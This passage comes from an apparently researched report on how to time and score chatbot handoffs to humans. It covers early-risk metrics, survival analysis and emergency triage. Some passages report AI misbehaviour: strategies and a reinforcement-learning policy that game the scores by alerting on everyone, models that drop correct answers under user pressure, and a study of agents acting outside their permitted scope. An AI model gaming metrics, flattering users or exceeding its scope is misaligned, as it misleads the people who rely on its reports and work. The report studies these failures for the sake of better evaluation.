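The penalty for a correct alert, *c*_tp, equals *c*_fn, so a very late alert gets the same penalty as no alert. The penalty for a false alarm, *c*_fp, is the share of users with depression in the 2017 data. *o* is a soft deadline, and evaluators usually report ERDE with *o* = 5 and *o* = 50. The expression in brackets is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at the deadline. With *o* = 5, the penalty for a correct alert is 0.12 after three posts, 0.5 after five and 0.88 after seven.

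If each turn counts as a post, System A has an ERDE5 of 0.295 and System B has 0.605. With *o* = 50, both have 0.113, because every handoff the systems made came long before the deadline, so only missed and unneeded handoffs add to the error.

The score also counts turns from the first message, regardless of when the handoff was due. System B handed off C6 at turn 8, six turns late, and received a penalty of 0.953. It would have received the same penalty for handing off C5 at turn 8, exactly when that handoff was due. A system that handed off all six conversations that needed it at the right turn, and made no other errors, would have an ERDE5 of 0.262, barely better than System A.

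This clock suits eRisk, the task it was built for, better than it suits handoffs. In eRisk, a user either has depression or does not, and the label covers the whole posting history. No post marks the onset, so a correct alert is always better when it comes earlier. The need for a handoff often arises partway through a conversation, such as when a refund dispute turns angry or a user first mentions a plan.

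The deadline can also change which system ranks first. *Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2023) reports results for detecting eating disorders in MentalRiskES, a similar contest for Spanish. With *o* = 30, the first-place system had an error of 0.018, against 0.099 for a baseline. With *o* = 5, that system's error rose to 0.334 and the baseline's to 0.163. The system's median alert came after six posts and the baseline's after two, so moving the deadline from after the sixth post to before it reversed their order.

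### Latency-weighted F1

Sadeque, Xu and Bethard proposed an alternative in 2018, in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*. It multiplies the ordinary F1 score by a factor for speed. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, give the version that the eRisk organisers use:

penalty(*k*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−*p*(*k* − 1)))

speed = 1 − median penalty over the correct alerts

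latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed.

As before, *k* is the number of posts the system read before its alert. The constant *p* determines how fast the penalty grows. Sadeque and colleagues chose it so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median number of posts per user, and the eRisk organisers use 0.0078, a value from the 2017 data. The organisers also calculate speed using only the at-risk users the system detected, instead of all at-risk users as in the original version, so missed users now lower F1 but not speed.

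The new score fixes several faults that the organisers list in ERDE. An alert after the first post has no penalty, so a system that is immediately right about everyone scores exactly 1, whereas its ERDE is slightly above 0. The penalty grows gradually instead of jumping near a deadline. The score is also easier to interpret, because readers can look at F1 and speed separately.

Latency-weighted F1 also separates good systems from useless ones far better than ERDE50 does. In the 2025 depression task, 102 of the 909 users had depression. One team's runs flagged every user and had an ERDE50 of 0.10, while another team's run found about 1 per cent of the users with depression and had an ERDE50 of 0.11. Their latency-weighted F1 scores were 0.20 and 0.02, and the best run scored 0.82.

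On the ten conversations, F1 is 0.833 for both systems. The median handoff came at turn 4 for System A and turn 10 for System B. With the organisers' value of *p*, the latency-weighted F1 scores are 0.824 and 0.804, only about 0.02 apart despite the six-turn gap. The penalty takes about 142 messages to reach 0.5, which suits Reddit histories with hundreds of posts but not a 12-turn chat. Setting *p* to about 0.1 makes the penalty reach 0.5 at turn 12, and the scores become 0.709 and 0.482.

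Like ERDE and the dashboards' averages, this score counts from the first message and not from the due moment.

### How to game each score

Scoring artificial systems on the same ten conversations shows what each measure rewards. One has perfect timing, one hands off every conversation at turn 1, and one never hands off. Lower values are better in the two ERDE columns, because ERDE is an error, and higher values are better in the others.

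| System | Golden Transfer (*T* = 3, *λ* = 0) | ERDE5 | ERDE50 | Latency-weighted F1 (*p* = 0.0078) | Latency-weighted F1 (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect timing | 1.000 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.986 | 0.827 |
| System A | 0.784 | 0.295 | 0.113 | 0.824 | 0.709 |
| System B | 0.372 | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.804 | 0.482 |
| Everyone at turn 1 | 0.308 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Never | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |

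System A does at least as well as System B in every column, but the gap ranges from zero to more than 0.4. Golden Transfer shows the largest gap because it is the only metric that measures from the moment the handoff was due. It still ranks System B below a system that never hands off, because that system gets full credit for the four conversations that needed no human, while System B gets very little for its late handoffs. Never handing off would fail on the Taobao clothing data, where only 8 per cent of dialogues needed no handoff. A developer would do better there by waiting for the customer to ask for a human, since such requests are easy to detect and always match a label.

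ERDE5 is the easiest to exploit. Handing off everyone at turn 1 scores much better than perfect timing, because the penalty is 0.1296 for a false alarm and 0.73 for waiting until turn 6. If the false-alarm penalty is raised to 0.6, the share of the ten conversations that needed a handoff, the error for handing off everyone rises to 0.251, which is still slightly better than the 0.262 for perfect timing.

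The 2025 eRisk result has a similar explanation. Let *π* be the share of users at risk, and suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of *π*. Alerting on nobody then has an average penalty of *π*, while alerting on everybody immediately has one of about *π*(1 − *π*). When *π* is 0.11, the penalties are 0.11 and 0.10, so two opposite and equally useless strategies score almost the same.

ERDE5 can also rank a hasty system above a more precise one. *An End-to-End Set Transformer* (Bucur, Cosma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that got the best ERDE5 in the 2022 gambling task, 0.015, although about three in four of its alerts were false. Another system, whose alerts were right 81 per cent of the time, had a worse ERDE5 of 0.020, apparently because its median alert came after three posts instead of one. Its latency-weighted F1 was much higher, at 0.862 against 0.410.

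Latency-weighted F1 also has a loophole, because the median does not reflect how late the slowest cases are. System A could postpone its handoffs in C2 and C4 to turn 12, making them eight and six turns late, but its median would still be turn 4 and its score would not change. In general, a system can leave just under half of the people it detects waiting until the end without lowering its measured speed.

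Alerting on everyone can also score well if many users are at risk. If *π* is the share of users at risk, the F1 score is 2*π*/(1 + *π*), which is only 0.20 when 11 per cent are at risk but 0.68 when 52 per cent are. In the 2025 MentalRiskES contest on gambling, described in *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2025), 83 of the 160 test users were at high risk and the rest at low risk. One entry's accuracy, precision and recall match those of a system that alerted on all 160. It came 27th out of 38 in the official ranking, which used a version of F1 that averages over both classes. But it had the best ERDE5 of any entry, and its latency-weighted F1 was 0.677, against 0.506 for the official winner.

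### Training towards the score

These loopholes matter more now that developers use the scores to train systems. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) builds its training objective from ERDE, so a model that improves on the objective also lowers its ERDE. In *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, Chiu (2026) trains a small neural network to decide when to raise an alert and uses ERDE50 to choose when to stop training it.

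In a validation test with 20 depressed users, Chiu's trained policy missed three of them. A fixed threshold on the same risk estimates missed none and had one more false alarm. The trained policy still had a slightly better ERDE50, 0.0267 against 0.0274, most likely because the fixed threshold found those three users well after the 50th post, when ERDE50 penalizes a late alert as much as no alert. Most people with depression would surely still benefit from help after 50 posts, so the two shouldn't score the same. On the official test, the trained policy again had the better ERDE50, 0.07 against 0.08, but the worse latency-weighted F1, 0.67 against 0.70.

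Chiu also tried reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. The resulting policy alerted on every user. Chiu attributes this to few possible actions and scarce rewards in a data set of 909 people. If the reward followed ERDE, its low penalty for false alarms would also have encouraged the policy to alert on everyone.

### What organisers and critics use now

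The eRisk organisers use several metrics rather than a single score. For 2025, Parapar and colleagues reported precision, recall, F1, ERDE5, ERDE50, the median number of posts before a correct alert, speed and latency-weighted F1. They rejected a variant of ERDE that measures delay as a percentage of the user's posts, because the number of posts still to come is unknown when a system runs live.

They also had each system rank users by risk after 1, 100, 500 and 1,000 posts, and checked how many of the top ten really had depression. This can expose problems that a score based on a single alert would miss. One team's best runs had a respectable latency-weighted F1 of 0.68, but the number of their top ten users who really had depression fell from nine after one post to none after 500. A service that uses a running risk score to decide whose case a human should see next would need to know about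 such a drop.

ERDE50 and latency-weighted F1 were both still in use in 2026. Among the ten teams that Chiu lists as having completed the depression task, the teams' median correct alerts came after 2 to 14 posts, but all their speed scores were between 0.95 and 1.00. Latency-weighted F1 was therefore almost the same as plain F1, and a team had little to gain from being faster. A chatbot evaluator who copied the formula and kept *p* at 0.0078 would see the same effect.

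*DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) describes another task, closer to a chatbot's work, in which systems interview simulated people and estimate how severe their depression is. The systems may not ask about depression directly, and the evaluation penalises them for the number of turns they use. Gong and Guecha's system stopped once it was confident enough about every symptom or its estimate had settled, and averaged 11.5 messages per conversation. Counting turns from the start is reasonable here because the simulated person's condition is fixed before the interview begins.

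Thompson and Errecalde (2025) question that clock for cases where risk develops over time. Everyone in the gambling data had some level of risk, so the task was to notice when a user crossed a threshold that called for more concern. Thompson and Errecalde suggest basing each user's ERDE deadline on that user's behaviour. They also argue that a false alarm raised on very little evidence may be worse than a later one about a user whose behaviour is ambiguous. Neither ERDE nor latency-weighted F1 accounts for this difference.

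For handoffs, an evaluator could easily set individual deadlines from the due moments. If each deadline falls three turns after the due moment, ERDE improves to 0.148 for System A and 0.028 for perfect timing, while System B stays at 0.585. Handing off everyone at turn 1 now scores 0.055, worse than perfect timing but still better than System A. Individual deadlines tie the lateness penalty to when each handoff is due, but premature handoffs still go unpenalized and unneeded ones are penalized only lightly. The evaluator would also have to raise the penalty for unneeded handoffs, and in practice the right penalty differs from case to case.

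*Cogniscope* (2026), a benchmark of simulated users whose cognitive health may decline, reports ERDE and a more direct measure, the number of days from the simulated onset of risk to the first detection. It compares models at fixed false-alarm rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, so a model gains no advantage by alerting on everyone. Because the count starts at onset, models are not penalised when a problem begins late. An evaluator of handoffs could do the same by adjusting each system's threshold until the rates of unneeded handoffs match, then comparing missed handoffs and delays. Systems A and B already match at 25 per cent, and each missed one handoff, so it is fair to compare their median delays, which differ by six turns.

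## Using survival analysis on handoff times

The median delays of Systems A and B differ by six turns, but neither median includes C5, which both systems missed. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that measures the time until an event when some cases end without that event. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live, because many patients are still alive when a study ends.

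### Why an average of the observed delays misleads

System B's five needed handoffs came 6, 7, 5, 6 and 6 turns after the due moment, an average of 6.0. If System B never handed off C2, its slowest case, the average would fall to 5.75 turns. System B would look faster even though one more person would get no help.

In C5, a handoff was due at turn 8, and the conversation ended at turn 12 without one. C5 is therefore censored, and four turns is only a lower bound on its delay. If an evaluator instead counts the end of the conversation as the handoff, the average delay over all six conversations is 5.67 turns, and C5 looks like System B's fastest handoff.

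Researchers sometimes have to treat the end of a record as an event. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analyses chat histories that 36 students donated and treats each student's last message as the moment of disengagement. The paper acknowledges that a student who kept using ChatGPT after donating would count as having stopped.

### The survival curve and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

A survival curve shows the share of cases in which the event has not happened yet. For handoffs, this is the share of users still waiting for a human after each turn, so a good system's curve falls quickly.

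The Kaplan-Meier estimate builds the curve one turn at a time. At each delay *d*, let *n*_d be the number of conversations still under observation and waiting, and *k*_d the number that the system hands off at that turn. The estimated hazard is *k*_d / *n*_d, and the estimated share still waiting after that turn is

*S*(*d*) = (1 − *k*_0/*n*_0) × (1 − *k*_1/*n*_1) × … × (1 − *k*_d/*n*_d).

A censored conversation counts in *n*_d only until its observation ends. The calculation for System B is as follows.

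| Delay in turns | Still waiting | Handoffs | Hazard | Kaplan-Meier share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The curve reaches zero at a delay of seven turns, as if System B had handed off every case. C5 dropped out before the first handoff, so the curve is the same as it would be without C5.

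The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a censored case would have behaved like the cases still under observation. If the test stopped C5 at turn 12, the curve is a guess about what a longer test would have found, rather than a description of what happened to the six users.

The same method produces a very different curve for System A. Of the five conversations that reached their due moment without a handoff, System A handed off two at once and two more a turn later. Its curve falls to 0.60 and then to 0.20, where it stays because C5 was never handed off. Both systems missed only that conversation, but the curves, read literally, mean that System B eventually reaches everyone while System A leaves a fifth of its users waiting.

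### The end of a conversation as a competing event

If the user in C5 closed the chat at turn 12, no later handoff was possible. The end of the conversation is then a competing event, and the right measure is the cumulative incidence, the probability that a handoff has happened by a given delay when conversations can also end without one. Write *h*_j for the handoff hazard at delay *j*, and *W*(*j* − 1) for the share of conversations that had neither ended nor led to a handoff by the turn before. Then

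*F*(*d*) = the sum of *h*_j × *W*(*j* − 1) over all delays *j* up to *d*.

After C5 ends, 5/6 of System B's conversations are still waiting. The handoff at delay 5 adds 1/5 × 5/6, or 1/6. The three at delay 6 add 3/4 × 4/6, or 3/6, and the last handoff adds 1/6. The cumulative incidence is therefore 5/6, the true share of these users who reached a human. The remaining 1/6 is C5.

Running a separate Kaplan-Meier analysis for each kind of event does not solve the problem. In this example, it would give a probability of 100 per cent for a handoff and about 17 per cent for an ending without one, which add up to more than 100 per cent. *Timing of First Alzheimer's Neuroimaging* (2026) warns of the same error in a study of when patients get a brain scan, where treating death as ordinary censoring overstates how many will get a scan.

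When the evaluator knows how every conversation turned out, the cumulative incidence is the running total of handoffs divided by the number of conversations. When a turn limit cut some conversations short and others ended on their own, the evaluator needs the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which treats the turn limit as censoring and the natural endings as competing events. The estimator requires a record of why each conversation stopped, which is harder to get in a live chat, where a silent user may or may not have left.

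When the clock starts at the due moment, a fixed turn limit also leaves some cases with less follow-up than others. With a limit of 12 turns, a tester can follow C6 for ten turns after its handoff was due, but C5 for only four. Cases in which the need appears late therefore drop out first. If these are also the hardest for a system to recognise, the Kaplan-Meier curve will make the system look faster than it is. A tester can avoid this by continuing every scripted conversation for the same number of turns after the due moment.

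### Premature handoffs come before time zero

System A's premature handoff in C3 has a delay of −1. A survival curve that starts at the due moment cannot include this handoff, because it happened before time zero. Counting it as a delay of zero would reward System A for an error. Leaving it out without comment would hide the error and compare five of System A's conversations with six of System B's.

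The evaluator should therefore report premature handoffs beside the curve. It also helps to count the turns at which each kind of handoff could have happened. Across the six conversations, both systems went through 22 turns before a handoff was due.

| | Turns before the due moment | Premature handoffs | Turns from the due moment on | Handoffs at those turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 22 | 1 (5%) | 11 | 4 (36%) |
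| System B | 22 | 0 (0%) | 40 | 5 (13%) |

A good system has a low handoff rate before a handoff is due and a high one from then on. A system that hands off at random would have about the same rate in both periods.

### Fitting the hazard as a regression on turns

The last table uses a data format that also suits a regression. The evaluator makes one row for each turn at which a conversation was still waiting, and marks the row 1 if the system handed off at that turn and 0 if not. From the due moment on, System B's six conversations give 40 rows, five of them marked 1. C5 contributes five rows of zeros, for delays 0 to 4, and nothing afterwards. An ordinary logistic regression on these rows estimates the hazard *h* at each turn:

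log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *α*_d + *βx*.

The term *α*_d sets the baseline hazard at delay *d*, and *x* is some property of the case or the system. Raising *x* by one multiplies the odds of a handoff at that turn by e^*β*. If *x* is 1 for a new version of a chatbot and 0 for the old one, an odds ratio of 2 means the new version has twice the odds of handing off a waiting case at any turn.

Ten conversations are far too few for this model. System B never handed off at delays 0 to 4, so the data cannot determine *α* at those delays, and only one conversation was left at delay 7. With a few hundred conversations, an evaluator could replace the separate *α* terms with a smooth curve over delay.

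### Restricted mean survival time

The restricted mean survival time summarises the curve in one number. It is the area under the curve up to a chosen limit *τ*, which for whole turns is

RMST(*τ*) = *S*(0) + *S*(1) + … + *S*(*τ* − 1).

The restricted mean survival time is the average wait if every wait longer than *τ* counts as *τ*. With *τ* set to four turns, it is 4.0 turns for System B, the maximum possible, and 1.2 turns for the five conversations that System A had not handed off early. Neither figure depends on an assumption about what would have happened in C5, because both systems left that user waiting for at least four turns. With *τ* set to seven turns, the Kaplan-Meier curve gives 6.0 for System B. Counting the user in C5 as waiting for all seven turns gives 6.2, which is more sensible if that user left without help.

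Some studies report a restricted mean without calling it one. Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots with scripted users who mentioned suicidal thoughts and then refused every referral, and counted how many refusals each chatbot sustained before it stopped recommending outside help. The script ended after ten refusals, when 27.4 per cent of the 2,550 conversations still included a referral. Claude Opus 5.5 sustained 0.01 refusals on average, which means it almost always stopped after the first. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.94, but it was usually still recommending help when the script ended, so nobody knows how many more refusals it would have sustained.

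A restricted mean can also hide large differences between systems. If one system hands off half its cases immediately and never hands off the rest, while another hands off every case after four turns, both have a restricted mean of four turns when the limit is eight. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents on a social network, reports separately whether a reply comes and, if it does, how fast. Evaluators can do the same for handoffs by publishing the cumulative incidence next to the restricted mean.

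### Choices that change the result

Cases that need a handoff should be plotted on a separate curve from cases that don't. If one curve covers both and starts at the first message, a system that hands off everyone at turn 1 looks perfect. Any handoff is an error in a case that doesn't need one, so the share of these cases not handed off should stay near 100 per cent. For both example systems, it falls to 75 per cent at turn 4, when they hand off C7. Time in these cases has to be measured from the first message, because there is no point at which a handoff becomes due.

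The user's level of risk often changes during a conversation, so the regression can include it as a covariate with a separate value for each turn. An evaluator using the five-level scale from MIRROR-Eval could then estimate how much a system's odds of handing off rise when a user moves from suicidal thought to suicidal planning. Each turn's row should contain only what was known at that turn. If every row held the highest level the user ever reached, the regression would use later messages to predict early handoffs. The estimate also depends on how much risk the system uncovers through its questions.

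Users who leave because no human came cause a more serious problem. A Kaplan-Meier analysis that censors them assumes they would have had the same chance of a later handoff as the users who stayed, although they left because the service was failing them. Suppose that at each turn after the due moment, a system hands off 10 per cent of waiting users and another 10 per cent give up. Half of the users eventually reach a human. If the developer makes the system less irritating and only 5 per cent give up at each turn, two-thirds reach a human. Despite this clear improvement, the average delay among users who reach a human gets worse, rising from 5 turns to 6.7, because more of them stay long enough to get a late handoff.

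The handoff hazard among waiting users stays at 10 per cent throughout, which correctly shows that the system became no faster at handing off. The cumulative incidence shows the share of users who had reached a human by a given time. As *Gone with the Record* (2022) explains, a cause-specific regression model estimates the hazard among cases that are still waiting, whereas the Fine-Gray model estimates effects on the cumulative incidence directly. *Studying Competing Events with Federated Cumulative Incidence Curves* (2026) warns that in an analysis of cumulative incidence, a medical treatment can seem protective merely because it causes more competing events. A chatbot that drives users away would likewise produce fewer late handoffs.

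Many survival models also assume proportional hazards, meaning that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every point in time. Systems A and B break this assumption. System A's hazard is 2/5 at the due moment, 2/3 one turn later and zero after that, while System B's is zero until delay 5 and then climbs to 1. A single hazard ratio would average an early period, when A is much faster, with a later one, when B is handing off cases and A has only C5 left. The evaluator can let the effect change with delay, or compare restricted means, which do not require proportional hazards.

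Finally, repeated runs of one script are not independent. Suppose an evaluator runs each of six scripts 50 times, and the correlation between runs of the same script is 0.5. The 300 runs then give about as precise an average as 12 independent conversations would. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, each chatbot's 150 conversations came from 15 opening messages, used ten times each. If a chatbot responds to the same message almost identically each time, those 150 conversations provide little more information than 15 would.

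When runs in the same group are not independent, the usual remedy is to resample whole groups to estimate uncertainty. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) ran 19,200 agents in groups of six. In some conditions the agents could see one another's choices, so the paper computed its confidence intervals by resampling whole trials instead of single agents. For handoff tests, the natural group is the script, so all runs of a script would be resampled together.

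### The claim-or-wait study

The same three researchers, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, ran a larger version of this experiment in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), using eight language models, most of them small or old by current standards. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model could claim a small reward, which ended the run, or wait. A model that waited to the end got twice as much. The researchers treated the first claim as the event and runs without a claim as censored at the last step.

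The researchers ran the game 84,540 times, varying the character the model played, whether it saw other agents' choices and whether it had to question itself before deciding. They report that 6.2 per cent of runs ended in a claim at the first opportunity and 17.6 per cent ended in a claim overall. The restricted mean time to a claim was 16.47 steps. In a discrete-time hazard regression, playing a child multiplied the odds of a claim at each step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds slightly, by a factor of 1.10.

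The paper also gives a median time to claiming of 17 steps. This cannot be the median for all runs, because about 82 per cent never claimed and the Kaplan-Meier curve therefore never falls to one half. The paper describes it as the median among runs that did claim, but that is inconsistent with the restricted mean of 16.47 steps. If 82 per cent of runs waited for 19 steps, they account for about 15.7 of the 16.47, which leaves the claiming runs an average of less than 5 steps. A median of 17 would require an average of at least 8.5.

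The unrounded figure, 16.9785, cannot be a median of whole steps either. Most likely, the researchers took a median for each of the 512 combinations of model and condition, with unclaimed runs set to the last step, and then averaged those medians. The 17.6 per cent may also be an average over combinations, because the paper reports 14,025 claims, which is 16.6 per cent of all runs. Manakina and colleagues report a similarly puzzling median of 14.8 steps, although 76 per cent of their runs ended without a claim. The share of runs without a claim and the restricted mean are safer to use.

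The hazard shapes are the most useful result for work on handoffs. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first few steps, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose at the start and again after step 14. Two models with the same overall claim rate could therefore need different fixes. The pooled regression cannot represent these differences, because it gives each model one constant shift of a shared curve.

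This study timed a failure of self-control, and no model handed anything to a human. Researchers timing handoffs can still use its recording method by logging every step, fixing the horizon in advance and counting the first irreversible choice. They can't interpret the results the same way, because every claim in the game was a failure and there was never a right time to make one. A spike in handoffs at the first turn could mean that a chatbot gives up before asking anything, or that its users arrive in an obvious emergency.

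### Time-to-Inconsistency

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) measured how long language models stick to a correct answer under pressure. They took 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept the conversations in which the model's first answer was right. The user challenged the answer up to eight times with set phrases such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations that stayed correct for all eight rounds counted as censored. Nine models produced 36,951 turns in total.

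For every turn, the researchers recorded features including the length of the user's message and how far its meaning had moved from the previous message. They then compared three kinds of survival model. A Cox model assumes proportional hazards. An accelerated failure time model assumes that each factor stretches or shrinks the time until the event. A random survival forest combines many decision trees and assumes no particular form.

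| Model | Pairs ranked correctly (C-index, higher is better) | Average forecast error (integrated Brier score, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Accelerated failure time (Weibull) | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| The same, with separate drift effects for each language model | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of conversations for which the model correctly predicts which conversation fails first. The models have similar C-indexes. Li and colleagues preferred the accelerated failure time models mainly because their forecast error was lower, and statistical checks supported dropping the Cox model. The effect of an abrupt change of meaning between messages varied over the conversation, which violates the Cox model's assumption of proportional hazards.

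However, the size of the advantage is doubtful, because one of the accelerated failure time models has a forecast error of exactly zero at round eight. No model could forecast perfectly which conversations survive, so the scoring probably mishandled the censored conversations at the end, where the Cox models did worst.

One of the main findings also needs caution. Li and colleagues conclude that abrupt changes of meaning make a wrong answer more likely, while the total change accumulated over the conversation protects against one. But accumulated change can only grow as a conversation continues, and the accelerated failure time models use summary figures for each conversation, so longer survival could produce the larger total rather than result from it. The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for accumulated change failed early, at a median of 4.2 rounds, which is hard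 to reconcile with a protective effect. An evaluator who predicted handoffs from the total number of worrying messages in each conversation would risk the same mistake.

The researchers also used the survival model to warn of failures early. At each turn *t*, it estimates the chance of a wrong answer within the next two turns as 1 − *S*(*t* + 2)/*S*(*t*), and raises an alert if this exceeds a threshold. In a test on 140 conversations, it raised an alert before the failure in 76 per cent of the 88 that failed, and in 19 per cent of the 52 that did not. The figures for a simple threshold on the change in meaning were 62 and 32 per cent respectively. The model's warnings came a median of two turns ahead, although the abstract describes them as coming "several turns" ahead.

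Li and colleagues mention timely handoffs to human operators as one use for such warnings. A warning two turns ahead could leave enough time to find a free operator, but the test was retrospective, so no alert affected a conversation. False alarms would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use. In the test, 63 per cent of conversations failed. If only 1 per cent failed, and the alert rates for failing and successful conversations stayed the same, about 4 per cent of the conversations with an alert would fail.

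Like the claim-or-wait study, this one timed failures. A short time is bad in both studies, whereas a short time to handoff is good once the handoff is due. The rolling forecast suits handoffs too, because a service could estimate at each turn the chance that a case will need a human within the next two turns. The evaluator would still have to measure separately how long the system took to act on the warning.

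### Studies that come closer to handoffs

The most direct application of event-time models to handoffs is in self-driving cars. In road tests, a disengagement occurs when the test driver takes over from the automated system because the car gives a warning or the driver judges it unsafe to continue. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) models these events for four manufacturers over calendar time, adjusting for the miles each car drove and treating the car's months of testing as its observation window. A car can disengage many times, so the analysis estimates the rate of repeated disengagements instead of the time to a single one. The same approach would suit an AI agent that gets a case back after a human has dealt with the difficult part.

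The records include when drivers took over, but not when they should have. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that disengagement counts miss dangerous behaviour when nobody intervened. A fall in the disengagement rate could therefore mean that the cars are driving better or that the drivers are less alert. Chatbot handoff counts are ambiguous in the same way unless the moments when a handoff was due are also labelled.

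*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models handoffs by AI agents as one of several competing events. Each attempt at a task can end in approved completion, a safe stop, or an action outside the agent's permitted scope. Otherwise, the agent continues. In a safe stop, the agent declares the task impossible or escalates it to a human. Running out of attempts counts as censoring if the limit was fixed in advance. But if the agent knows how many attempts remain, the results apply only to that limit, because this knowledge may change when the agent stops.

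The model separates attempts to stop from successful stops. In one incident that Bouke cites, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abort a task, but the command was misconfigured. A log of only completed stops would show a hazard of zero despite these attempts. Evaluators of handoffs should likewise record requests for a human that the surrounding software failed to carry out.

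No published study appears to have used survival analysis to time a chatbot's handoffs from the moment they were due, partly because the data is missing. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of AI agents published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found that 79 did not distinguish running out of attempts from failing. Only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 26 released even part of their step-by-step records. None released all the data the full model needs. Bouke does not estimate any handoff delays, and safe stops include both handing a case to someone and simply giving up.

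The audit is one researcher's reading of a fast-growing literature, and a second, blind extraction agreed with it only moderately on several questions. But the gaps are large enough that Bouke's conclusions hold even if every unclear case is counted in the evaluations' favour. Evaluators could fill most of these gaps with little work by publishing one row per turn with the event that occurred, stating the turn limit and whether the system was told it, and recording separately whether each conversation ended through a handoff, a failure, the user leaving or the turn limit.

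## What emergency medicine shows about the cost of delay

Survival analysis measures how long people wait for a human, but not how much the wait harms them. Emergency department staff decide who can wait and for how long, and researchers have compared waiting times with deaths among millions of patients. Hospital wards are an even closer parallel to AI handoffs, because ward staff have to notice that a patient is getting worse and call a specialist team.

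### How triage scales set a maximum wait

When patients arrive at an emergency department, trained staff sort them by urgency. The Australasian Triage Scale and the Manchester Triage System both use five categories and set a maximum wait for each. The Australasian figures below come from the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023), and the Manchester figures from *Performance of the Manchester triage system in older emergency department patients*.

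| Category | Australasian maximum wait | Australasian target (share of patients within the limit) | Manchester maximum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | immediate | 100% | immediate |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 75% | 60 minutes |
| 4 | 60 minutes | 70% | 120 minutes |
| 5 | 120 minutes | 70% | 240 minutes |

In the Manchester system, the nurse picks one of 52 flowcharts based on the patient's main symptom, such as shortness of breath, and checks for signs such as severe pain or danger to life. The Australasian policy allows two to five minutes for the assessment. It also calls for reassessing waiting patients regularly and assigning a new category if their condition changes.

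From the third category on, the Manchester limits are twice as long as the Australasian ones. Unless the two scales sort patients very differently, they cannot both mark the point where waiting becomes dangerous. In its guidance on the Australasian scale, the Royal New Zealand College of General Practitioners describes the link between the limits for categories 1 to 4 and patients' outcomes as an assumption. The limit for category 5 is only a standard of service.

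The Emergency Severity Index also has five levels, but it ranks patients without setting a maximum wait for each level. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition*, staff first judge how stable each patient is and how likely to deteriorate, then sort the stable patients by the resources they will probably need. An evaluator could use such a ranking to check whether the most urgent cases were handled first, but would need another standard to decide when a case was late.

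If handoffs had maximum waits by category, the same delay could be acceptable in one category and too long in another. If each turn in the ten example conversations takes two minutes, System B's five needed handoffs came 10 to 14 minutes after they were due. That would be too long for all five in category 1, four in category 2 and none in category 3. System A's longest delay, two minutes, would be too long only in category 1.

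Like any count of late handoffs, the Australasian targets don't measure how late each case was. A department can meet its category 2 target even if a fifth of its category 2 patients wait indefinitely.

### Why trauma care tolerates more over-triage

*Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients* reports that US health bodies recommend an under-triage rate below 5 per cent and an over-triage rate of no more than 25 to 35 per cent in trauma care. The limits differ because the errors have different consequences. *Effectiveness of a two-tiered trauma team activation system* reports that under-triage can worsen a patient's outcome, whereas over-triage mainly burdens the hospital. Over-triage can also affect other patients, because a trauma team called to a minor injury is not available elsewhere.

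The evidence on deaths mostly supports this reasoning. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites a study in which 30 per cent of under-triaged patients died, compared with 21 per cent of those triaged correctly. Under-triaged patients were those who met a criterion for a full trauma team but did not get one. The paper's own under-triaged group was much smaller, and everyone in it survived.

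Like the rate of unneeded handoffs, the over-triage rate depends on its denominator. Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured patients have severe injuries, and the hospital calls the trauma team for 95 of them. If over-triage is a share of the 900 patients with minor injuries, a limit of 35 per cent allows 315 unnecessary calls. If it is a share of all trauma team calls, the same limit allows about 51.

Few services meet the limits for both under-triage and over-triage. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1 to 71.9 per cent and over-triage from 19 to 79 per cent. The Dutch limit for under-triage is 10 per cent. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no inclusive trauma system meets the Dutch or US limit without excessive over-triage. A developer who promises a chatbot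 with almost no missed handoffs and few unnecessary ones is promising more than these services have achieved.

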